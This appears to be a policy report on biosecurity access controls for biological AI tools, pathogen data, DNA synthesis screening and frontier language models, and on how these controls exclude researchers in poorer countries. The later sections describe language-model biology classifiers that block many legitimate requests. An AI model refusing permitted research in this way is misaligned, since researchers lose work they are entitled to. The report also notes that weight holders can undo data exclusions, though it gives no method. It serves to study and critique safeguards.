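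This standard is relative, and the predictors already available included the company's own AlphaFold 2. A developer could pass the same test with a long series of slightly stronger tools without ever having to ask whether the series as a whole had become dangerous. That worry seems slight for structure prediction. A company that considered the model safe also had little biosecurity reason to withhold its weights from commercial laboratories.

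### The limits of present tools

Even the tools in the red band may be less useful to an attacker than their descriptions suggest, because biological models are most reliable on sequences that resemble their training data. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of the field up to spring 2026, found that foundation models (large general models that other developers adapt to particular tasks) still did badly on unfamiliar cases, especially the effects of mutations in viruses. Smaller models built for one purpose beat the general ones on specific tasks, such as predicting gene activity.

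Evo 2, one of the largest genome models, has similar limits. The sequences it generates do not reproduce the long-range organisation of real genomes well, according to Chan and colleagues, and the working phages produced with it were similar to known ones. Designs from protein tools also often fail in the laboratory.

In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) argued that managed access is probably not the right response to the risks of current biodesign tools, because security specialists had not said clearly which threats developers should guard against and the academic groups that build most of these tools could not afford to run the controls. But Rivera also expected that more advanced tools might need stricter controls in the near to medium term. Capabilities are advancing, and Chan and colleagues cite a case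 in which the language model Claude designed new binding proteins on its own and experiments confirmed that they worked.

Poor generalisation limits legitimate research as well as misuse. For example, a model that cannot predict what a mutation does to the Lassa virus cannot help a Nigerian virologist study that mutation's effects.

### Models for selected researchers

Some developers withhold a whole model. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Such proteins can block a virus or form the working part of a diagnostic test. Chan and colleagues report that, in tests on seven targets, AlphaProteo's designs bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods.

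That scientist can use RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released as open-source software in December 2025. It runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Teran also describes work in which RFdiffusion produced proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as therapeutic antibodies do. A laboratory with a graphics processor and someone who can run the software can therefore probably replace AlphaProteo with another good tool.

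Bengio and colleagues list the limits on AlphaProteo among the safeguards against misuse, though outsiders could not easily tell such limits from commercial secrecy. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla give outsiders no access to their latest models, and Isomorphic attributes much of its newest system's performance to private data and methods. Commercial secrecy may restrict poorer researchers' access more than safety controls do. Google DeepMind (2026) and Isomorphic have since published a joint approach that aims to stop people misusing their models and to help scientists and governments use them against outbreaks. West African laboratories that handle Lassa fever and Ebola would be natural candidates for access under the second aim.

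### Data left out of training

Other developers release the model but leave risky material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The company EvolutionaryScale did something similar with ESM3, a model that generates proteins. It left out certain viral proteins and other pathogen-related sequences when it trained ESM3-open, the version whose weights it published.

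Both exclusions reduced what the models could do with viruses, as their developers intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, or roughly how well a variant functions and multiplies. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Researchers have since shown that people who hold a model's weights can undo such exclusions. Exclusions therefore hinder casual users more than determined ones, and a small laboratory with an honest purpose may be closer to a casual user in skill and money.

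Evo 2's developers removed viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. This excludes far more than possible weapons, because eukaryotes include cattle, cassava and mosquitoes as well as people. The developers kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, so the exclusion does not affect scientists who hope to treat resistant infections with phages.

### Five levels for pathogen data

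The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 each decided for themselves what to leave out. A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would replace such private decisions with a common system that sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels and controls the riskiest data before any developer can train on it. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. The table is based on the account of Bloomfield and colleagues, who call their examples preliminary.

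| Level | Data that falls in it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, though providers may monitor use |
| 1 | Genomes, proteins and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape diagnosis | Accredited identity and a hardware security key |
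| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for a particular use, inside a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse in these ways than the natural forms | Screening beforehand, inside a secure environment with further checks |

In the secure environments, researchers run their code on a locked-down system where the data is kept, and can export only results that have passed a check. Someone who trained a model there on the most hazardous data could not export its raw weights.

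The rules would apply only to new data, leaving decades of virus sequences in public databases. This spares existing research but limits the protection to what laboratories have yet to measure. Bloomfield and colleagues are most concerned about experiments that record how changes in a virus alter its behaviour, because they assume models learn more from these records than from sequences. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, the levels would need revision.

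Poorer laboratories might gain from the scheme, because developers would have less reason to withhold their models if governments controlled the few datasets that matter most. A laboratory in Kampala may need free model weights more often than data on enhanced viruses. Rivera is warier of data controls, because overly strict ones would also hold back useful tools in a field that has little data compared with the text used to train language models. The two positions are compatible if the controlled levels stay narrow, but Level 1 as drafted is broad enough to cover the genome of every dengue virus that a hospital in Dhaka sequences from now on.

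Outbreaks are the hardest case for these restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because rapid sharing does the most good then. This exception works better for new diseases than for those that recur or persist. Lassa fever returns to Nigeria every year, and dengue is always present in much of tropical Asia. If constant spread counts as an ongoing outbreak, data on these viruses would stay open permanently. Otherwise, restrictions would apply in quieter periods, when researchers should be preparing for the next surge. Someone would also have to declare the outbreak over, and by then anyone could have copied the data.

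The proposed scheme relies on the US Congress, which would create an independent Pathogen Data Board and fund a secure platform so that small laboratories could comply. Scientists would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. A laboratory in Sierra Leone could not count on Congress to pay for its access. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

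### Whose viruses they are

Many of the viruses that these measures cover do most of their damage in lower-income countries.

| Disease | Virus family | Where it does most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | Arenaviruses | West Africa |
| Ebola | Filoviruses | Central and West Africa |
| Dengue | Flaviviruses | Tropical Asia and Latin America |
| Rift Valley fever | Phenuiviruses | Africa and the Arabian Peninsula |
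| Nipah | Paramyxoviruses | Bangladesh and India |
| Rabies | Rhabdoviruses | Asia and Africa |
| Cassava mosaic disease, in plants | Geminiviruses | Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia |

All of these viruses infect eukaryotes, so Evo 2's exclusion covers them. Their newly sequenced genomes would start at Level 1, and measurements of how the human viruses spread or cause disease would probably belong at Level 3.

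The same measures cover influenza, measles and HIV, so they are not aimed at poor countries. But virologists who study influenza have more alternatives. Epoch AI counted 38 recent models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Lassa fever research has attracted less money and produced less data. A general model trained on many viruses might be most useful for viruses that have no specialized model, and the exclusion removes that possibility.

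Much of the disease burden in poor countries comes from pathogens outside these restrictions, such as the parasites that cause malaria and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera. Evo 2's developers did not remove these pathogens' genomes from the training data, and the Biosecurity Data Levels would put data on them at Level 0. ESM3-open might cover them less fully, because EvolutionaryScale also left out some non-viral pathogen sequences.

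The table lists possible losses, but evidence of actual losses is harder to find. Bloomfield and colleagues cite test results showing that the filtered models perform worse on viruses, but these results don't show whether anyone working on Lassa fever had hoped to use the models. Better evidence would be a project that a team in Nigeria dropped, or did less well, because Evo 2 had no arenavirus data. It would also help to compare how often virologists and other biologists in the same country use the filtered models.

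The loss so far is probably small. Few scientists in the poorest countries have published work that draws even on AlphaFold, which is easier to use. General models were also already poor at predicting viral mutations, so the excluded data might not have made them much more accurate. Neither reason will apply for long if models and training improve, because virologists lose more from using a version without viral data as general models get better.

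The Biosecurity Data Levels could also burden the people who collect the data. Laboratories near an outbreak are often the first to sequence the virus. Under the proposal, the lead scientist would have to classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review that decision. If the data then went to a secure platform abroad, a Nigerian team might have to apply for permission to use measurements its own colleagues had made from Nigerian patients.

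### The case for withholding

Supporters of these measures can answer that little is restricted and that people in poorer countries have the most to lose from a pandemic. Only 13 of more than 1,100 tools are red, and the data controls would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. But while a tuberculosis researcher would hardly notice the controls, they could cover most of the field for someone who works only on haemorrhagic fevers.

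The claim about pandemics is stronger, but it needs qualifying. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to build a dangerous agent, and that the resulting catastrophe could affect people worldwide. Covid-19 gives some idea of who would suffer. The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years. Lower-middle-income countries, with a little over two-fifths of the world's population, had 53 percent of those deaths, and upper-middle-income countries had another 28 percent. Low-income countries had only 4 percent, probably because their populations are young and many deaths there go unrecorded. An engineered pathogen might not spare the young, and richer countries would probably get vaccines first again.

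Even so, a pandemic's toll is a reason to withhold something only if withholding it makes a pandemic less likely. Eight of the 13 red tools are already public, and people can undo the exclusions in open-weight models, so present measures probably reduce the risk only slightly, though even a slight reduction may be worthwhile. If leaving out virus data lowered the chance of one pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 by one in 10,000, it would save about 1,500 lives on average. If deaths were distributed as they were in the Covid-19 pandemic, 85 percent of those lives, nearly 1,300, would be in low- and middle-income countries. Lassa fever kills about 5,000 people a year, by a common but rough estimate, so if the same exclusion delayed a fully effective Lassa vaccine by three months, it would lead to about as many deaths as it prevented.

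Nobody knows either number, and the one in 10,000 is only an illustration. But the comparison shows why the choice of viruses matters. Withholding data on a virus that spreads easily between people could prevent a lot of harm. The case is weaker for Lassa virus, which people mostly catch from rats, and weaker still for the cassava viruses, which can ruin a harvest but cannot infect people. Evo 2's developers removed data on all of these viruses.

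## How do tiered access and identity checks work, and whom do they turn away?

Withholding a model excludes everyone outside the developer's circle, whatever their purpose. Under managed access, the developer admits users who meet stated criteria, so a virologist in West Africa who meets them might get to use a model that would otherwise stay private. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, contains the most detailed proposal for such criteria. Developers may adopt or adapt the proposal but are not required to.

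### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

Carter and Butchello sort tools by how much they could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and recommend stricter checks as the risk rises. They also distinguish between giving a user the full model (its code, training data and weights) and giving hosted access. Hosts can monitor how people use a tool, so they may apply the lighter check from the next risk level down.

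| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity, and that probably won't work on other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
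| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, produces designs very unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Developers would usually have to judge this themselves, and many have no biosecurity expert to ask. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels.

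Some developers already check users more strictly than this framework would require. Google DeepMind, for example, vets everyone who requests AlphaFold 3's weights, even though the model resembles the framework's level 1 example.

### What an applicant has to show

An applicant at one level must also pass the checks for the levels below it. To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, someone needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. Software can test whether the contact details work. An institutional email address is the simplest evidence of the link, but a host may also accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the host doesn't know the institution, it can look for a website or other public information.

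The host checks applicants more closely if they need to show a reason to use the tool. It confirms their identity through a phone or video call or a government identity document. It then looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an ORCID record, a free online profile listing a researcher's work. If these are inconclusive, the host can again accept a reasonable explanation. Applicants may also have to complete a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists.

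For a specific project, the host asks for evidence of the plans, such as a grant document, proof that the institution supports or oversees the work, or confirmation from a colleague who knows about it.

Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews with people behind six existing or planned managed access schemes, then with 15 other people. They discussed a full draft at a virtual workshop in September 2025. The 30 participants they name all work for organisations based in North America or Europe.

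The paper nonetheless warns that measures of legitimacy often favour users at well-resourced, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, "particularly in the Global South". Several interviewees wanted more flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. The warning comes from people who know such checks well, but nobody counted how many honest applicants the checks turned away.

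### A virologist with a free email address

An invented case illustrates how much a researcher's access depends on the host. A virologist studies Lassa fever at a public laboratory in Sierra Leone. The laboratory has four scientists, who use free email addresses because it has no website or email domain. She has co-written two papers but has no ORCID record. The health ministry pays her salary, and she has no grant.

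Suppose one host uses software to reject anyone whose email domain doesn't match a known institution, while another has a person read each application and accept other evidence.

| Risk level and access | What she must show | Automated host | Host with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full model | Nothing | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1, hosted | Nothing | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2, full model | Affiliation | Refused | Probably accepted |
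| 2, hosted | Nothing | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3, full model | Affiliation, identity and a reason | Refused | Possibly accepted |
| 3, hosted | Affiliation | Refused | Probably accepted |
| 4, full model | All of the above and a specific project | Refused | Doubtful |
| 4, hosted | Affiliation, identity and a reason | Refused | Possibly accepted |

The automated host gives her three of the eight kinds of access, while the human reviewer might give her seven. Both could claim to follow the framework, because Carter and Butchello offer its checks as guidance. The automated host's refusals are especially frustrating because its software rejects her before anyone asks for her passport, which she would gladly show.

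Even a sympathetic reviewer may hesitate to give the applicant access to the full model at level 4. She has no grant document, and only the laboratory's director can confirm her project. The director also uses a free email address, so the reviewer would have to confirm the director's identity first.

Unfortunately, the most useful model for her is probably one trained on dangerous viruses and tested against real variants. Her short publication list also counts against her at levels 3 and 4, although a good model might help her publish more. A biologist who breeds soybeans, by contrast, may never need anything above level 2.

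Hosted access would help her because the check is lighter and the host provides the computers. Carter and Butchello therefore consider it an important way to achieve equitable access. But they suggest that a host might flag anyone who asks a general tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, and nearly all her requests would be. A Lassa specialist at Oxford would set off the same flags, but could probably clear them faster.

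She couldn't simply get a copy from a colleague abroad either. Carter and Butchello recommend licences that forbid users from sharing tools at levels 3 and 4. At level 2 the colleague could share the tool only with someone who meets the same standard of legitimacy.

Cost may push developers towards the automated check, since otherwise someone has to read the applications. Carter and Butchello expect that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even the simple checks at level 2. One small foundation they interviewed had not needed formal checks because it mostly worked with people it already knew. This approach costs little, but it doesn't help researchers the foundation doesn't know, such as someone applying from Sierra Leone.

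Academic developers may also choose not to restrict access to their models. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic points out that promotion committees reward openly released models and would give little credit for one with managed access. If most university groups keep publishing their weights for that reason, the virologist and everyone else will have free access to their tools.

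### When institutions vouch for their staff

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes moving much of the checking to the applicant's employer. It argues that software cannot reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so a host should assess whether the person designing the protein can be trusted. The proposal is based on the know-your-customer system that banks use against money laundering.

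The proposal applies three successive tiers of control to each user. In the first, a researcher applies through an institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose and takes responsibility for the researcher. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. The second tier compares the model's output with known pathogens and harmful functions. The third checks for patterns over time that don't fit the declared purpose.

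For example, someone developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble influenza proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they match the declared purpose, and the work continues. The same sequences would lead to a more serious review if the person had said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

This system could suit some African researchers better than a check on email addresses. A scientist at a large Nigerian university might use a personal address, but the university knows who its staff are. If hosts recognised the university, its approval would count for more than the email address.

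The virologist's four-person laboratory is worse off. Each host chooses its own criteria for trusting an institution, and Feldman and colleagues suggest four factors: a biosafety committee, US federal research funding that comes with oversight, a record of compliance, and an existing relationship with the host. A small ministry laboratory may have none of these, and it can't build a record of compliance with a host that has never given it access.

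The remaining route is sponsorship, in which a recognised institution applies on behalf of a collaborator, visitor or independent researcher. The institution must vet that person and supervise their use of the tool, and its standing suffers if they misuse it. A British university that already works with the virologist might accept that risk, but one that knows her only from an email has little reason to. Feldman and colleagues would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk, although the institution might just not have had time to read the request.

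Requiring a sponsor would make access depend on whom a researcher knows. Scientists with strong foreign partners were already among the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, which needed no sponsor. The requirement would probably widen their advantage, and might leave the virologist dependent on a partner who can withdraw support or choose the project.

Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that someone who misuses one tool cannot move to another. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose access for all its staff. These measures make sense against real misuse, but an honest researcher misjudged by one host could lose access to every tool at once. The paper leaves deadlines and appeals to whoever runs the system.

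Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience, because researchers already need institutional approval for laboratory work and grants. That is probably true at a large American university. They add that identity checks have not stopped banks from processing huge numbers of payments around the world. But the volume of payments doesn't measure how many people cannot open an account. Many banks responded to money-laundering rules by dropping charities and money-transfer firms that served poor countries, because the fees were small and the possible penalties large. A model host has a similar incentive to turn away a small laboratory if it would be blamed for admitting an attacker and would lose almost nothing by refusing the laboratory.

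### What DNA companies have learned

Companies that make DNA to order have checked their customers for much longer than AI developers have. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus chemically, and private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Several large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol.

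*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual process. When a customer opens an account, the DNA synthesis company checks the customer's identity and basic legitimacy. It later checks the shipping and payment details for each order. Software compares the ordered DNA with sequences of concern, which are stretches that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If the software finds a match, the company investigates who will use the DNA and what for.

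Most customers never order a sequence of concern, so they go through only the basic check. The Lassa virologist would often need the full check, even for a harmless fragment for a diagnostic test.

Guidance on these investigations is becoming more uniform. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four 2024 policies, issued by the US government, the British government, the gene synthesis consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. Under all four, companies should check the customer's institution when an order contains a sequence of concern. Under the British and consortium policies, they should also ask for a government identity document. A company may also ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello recommend less than this for AI tools, because DNA is a physical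 ingredient and a model's output is only information.

Companies have found that some of these signals work badly outside rich countries. DNA suppliers told Carter and colleagues that genuine scientists in some parts of sub-Saharan Africa, including staff at respected universities, commonly use personal email accounts. Names written in non-Latin scripts are harder to compare with sanctions lists, and an innocent customer may share a name with a listed person.

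The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, ran into a similar problem when it drafted a standard order form. In the draft, it asked every established life-science institution for a formal biosafety sign-off. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur and the vaccine coalition CEPI, have no formal sign-off process. It now recommends that companies accept other evidence, such as proof that the institution is a legal entity and provides biosafety training.

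These reports come from people in the industry and don't show how often anyone loses an order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many customers might have trouble with the email check. Of the 134 researchers it profiled from around the world, 26 (19 percent) had no institutional email address. The sample was drawn from publications, patents and news reports, so it leaves out scientists with little public record, who may be even less likely to have an institutional address.

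In the main part of the study, AI models and two human experts checked 41 of the profiles, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. They had to raise a flag if they found a problem or could not find the information. A scientist with little public information could therefore look much like one with something to hide, at least until someone followed up. The best AI model made the right choice 90.2 percent of the time and the humans 89.0 percent, a negligible difference.

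*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the AI models made more mistakes with Chinese customers' email addresses. More of these customers used personal addresses, which the models often failed to flag. These mistakes favoured the customers. The problem is the rule that treats a personal address as suspicious, and a more accurate model would have applied it more consistently, flagging more honest Chinese scientists.

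### Cost, delays and other suppliers

Acelas and colleagues cite estimates that investigating the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, while screening the sequence costs £0.53. A short synthetic gene may cost only about $100, so a company could easily lose money on a small order from a laboratory it doesn't know. It might absorb the cost, raise its prices or turn the customer away.

AI could weaken that incentive. In the same study, checks by human experts cost $14.04 per customer, while checks with AI help cost $1.18, including a person's time to make the final decision. Neither figure includes writing to the customer for more documents, the stage when an unfamiliar laboratory is likely to need the most attention.

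No DNA company seems to publish refusals, waiting times or extra charges by country, so nobody can say how customers in lower-income countries fare. Screening may be a minor nuisance compared with ordinary supply problems. The headline of a BioSpectrum India interview, *The biggest challenges in sourcing synthetic DNA*, lists turnaround time, customisation, logistics and supply reliability, but not screening. However, that is one person's view of India, which has a large biotechnology industry.

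Reformers have not set a numerical target for access either. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) says the funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants buying DNA to remain "low-cost and low-friction" for legitimate customers, but it gives no figure for that goal, so it would be hard to tell whether the industry had missed it.

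A customer refused by one company can often try another. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Many suppliers in lower-income countries have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject. Having other suppliers to turn to probably limits how much a refusal harms honest customers, but an attacker can use the same suppliers.

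### New American rules and S. 3741

That alternative may shrink under a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The policy requires anyone who receives US federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

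The policy also applies to subrecipients, who receive part of another institution's grant. If that includes foreign partners, a laboratory in Sierra Leone with a share of an American grant would have to use an approved supplier, even if another were closer or cheaper. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution, which might make American universities more cautious about taking on small partners.

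The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a U.S. Senate bill, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to screen for listed sequences and verify customers' identity and legitimacy. Auditors would test companies at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000.

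Under the bill's safeguards, companies would not have to screen customers for clearly harmless products, which would help everyone. They could also offer faster review to institutional customers with "demonstrated records of legitimacy", including accredited universities. This could put foreign laboratories at a disadvantage, because the bill doesn't say whether foreign accreditation counts. A company could treat the University of Nairobi exactly like Stanford, but it would have to learn about Kenyan accreditation, and the bill gives it no particular reason to.

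U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It had not become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

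American rules could affect customers who never buy from an American company. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, even if no treaty requires it. A laboratory in Dhaka could then face checks that its government did not help design.

### How one rule produces unequal exclusion

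A rule that is the same for everyone may still refuse one group far more often than another. In an example with invented numbers, a developer receives 10,000 applications, all from honest researchers, 9,000 at famous institutions and 1,000 at unfamiliar ones. It accepts anyone who has an institutional email address and at least one publication that its software can find.

| Invented figures | Famous institutions | Unfamiliar institutions |
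|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Fail the email check | 180 (2%) | 300 (30%) |
| Pass it but fail the publication check | 441 (5% of the remaining 8,820) | 210 (30% of the remaining 700) |
| Total refused | 621 | 510 |
| Share refused | 6.9% | 51% |

The developer turns away more than half of applicants from unfamiliar institutions, but may think it is generous because it approves almost 89 percent of applicants overall. If everyone it refused complained, most of the complaints would come from famous institutions, because they sent nine times as many applicants. Adding a second check increased refusals among applicants from unfamiliar institutions, since each required document is another chance to fail.

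Suppose the developer then has a person review every refusal. The reviewer recognises the famous institutions and clears 90 percent of their rejected applicants, but can clear only half of those from unfamiliar institutions. Refusals fall to 62 at famous institutions and 255 at unfamiliar ones. The review helps hundreds of people, but an honest applicant from an unfamiliar institution is now about 37 times as likely to be refused as one from a famous institution, up from about seven times.

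Some inequality might be justified if researchers at unfamiliar institutions were more likely to misuse a tool, but nobody has shown that they are. Working at such an institution clearly does make an honest person's documents harder to verify. An attacker could set up a fake laboratory, and Feldman and colleagues admit that a well-resourced state could do this convincingly. But people at well-known institutions can also be attackers. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who could probably have passed every check in the NTI framework.

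Real approval rates by country would show whether these invented figures resemble what happens in practice. No developer of a biological AI tool appears to publish such rates, and the NTI framework contains no recommendation to do so. Google DeepMind, at least, could probably calculate them already, because its request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights records every applicant's country.

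## Who can use the restricted biology models of the large AI companies?

Controls on frontier language models could affect far more researchers than the controls on AlphaFold 3 do, because a biologist who never needs the weights of a specialised tool may still ask a chatbot for help every week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all block some biology requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted organisations a model, or looser blocks, that the public does not get.

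### Why the safeguards catch honest researchers

The companies began adding strong biology safeguards in 2025, as their models became good enough that they might help an attacker. Anthropic activated stricter protections that May, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Google DeepMind later found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold for biological and similar weapons, but not the higher critical level. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study of which biology questions language models refuse, reports that the company added precautions anyway.

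Early evidence of the danger was thin. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' overall performance in virology laboratory work, although so many people failed in both groups that the trial could have missed a modest effect. Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

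The main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for restricted biology. When Anthropic's classifier detects it, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. As with the specialised tools, honest and dangerous requests can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen. Attackers can exploit this by presenting their work as ordinary research, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

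Because attackers are rare, most blocked users will be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten in every million biology requests come from an attacker, and that a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It would block nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A developer could defend that tradeoff if one of the nine might have led to a pandemic, but the users who sent the legitimate requests would still need another way to do their work.

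Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure includes sessions unrelated to biology, such as writing code or emails. In August the company retrained the classifier that flags biology requests, and the number redirected to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. People with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

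### The programmes in November 2026

| Programme | Who may apply | Country limit | Price | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind, main route (OpenAI) | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | None listed | Paid, by model and contract | Rosalind models in ChatGPT; the API needs separate approval |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (OpenAI) | University laboratories, through the lead scientist | United States only | Free seats | Rosalind models without the API |
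| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations whose mission includes biology research | None listed | No separate fee listed | Use of OpenAI's ordinary models for approved biology |
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Teams with a defensive project, including universities and non-profits | Open globally | Free | Rosalind models through the API |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations doing biomedical research | Claude's general geographic restrictions | $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2 | Claude Mythos, and looser biology safeguards on other Claude models |

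GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life-science research, such as analysing genomes and planning experiments. It launched in April 2026 for enterprise customers in the United States only. OpenAI has since opened it to more kinds of customer and divided it into two access tiers, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The lower tier, Discovery, uses an older model with stricter monitoring and supports everyday work such as reviewing literature and interpreting protocols. The higher tier, Research, includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use.

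The conditions for access suit large institutions. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an applicant organisation needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, "enterprise-grade" security and a named person accountable for safety. The person applying must also pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. A four-person ministry laboratory could easily name someone accountable for safety but would struggle to show that it has enterprise-grade security.

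The Rosalind Academic Plan gives American university laboratories free access. A laboratory in Ghana doing the same work would have to pay for access or get it through the biodefence programme.

Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's ordinary models. Approved uses can include vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allows an organisation to apply without an existing contract, in which case OpenAI's standard services agreement applies. Whoever signs must have authority to commit the organisation, so a young virologist would have to persuade a university's lawyers to sign. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI for third-party claims that arise if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies from the duty to compensate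 if the law forbids them to accept it, which may help some public universities.

A similar scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

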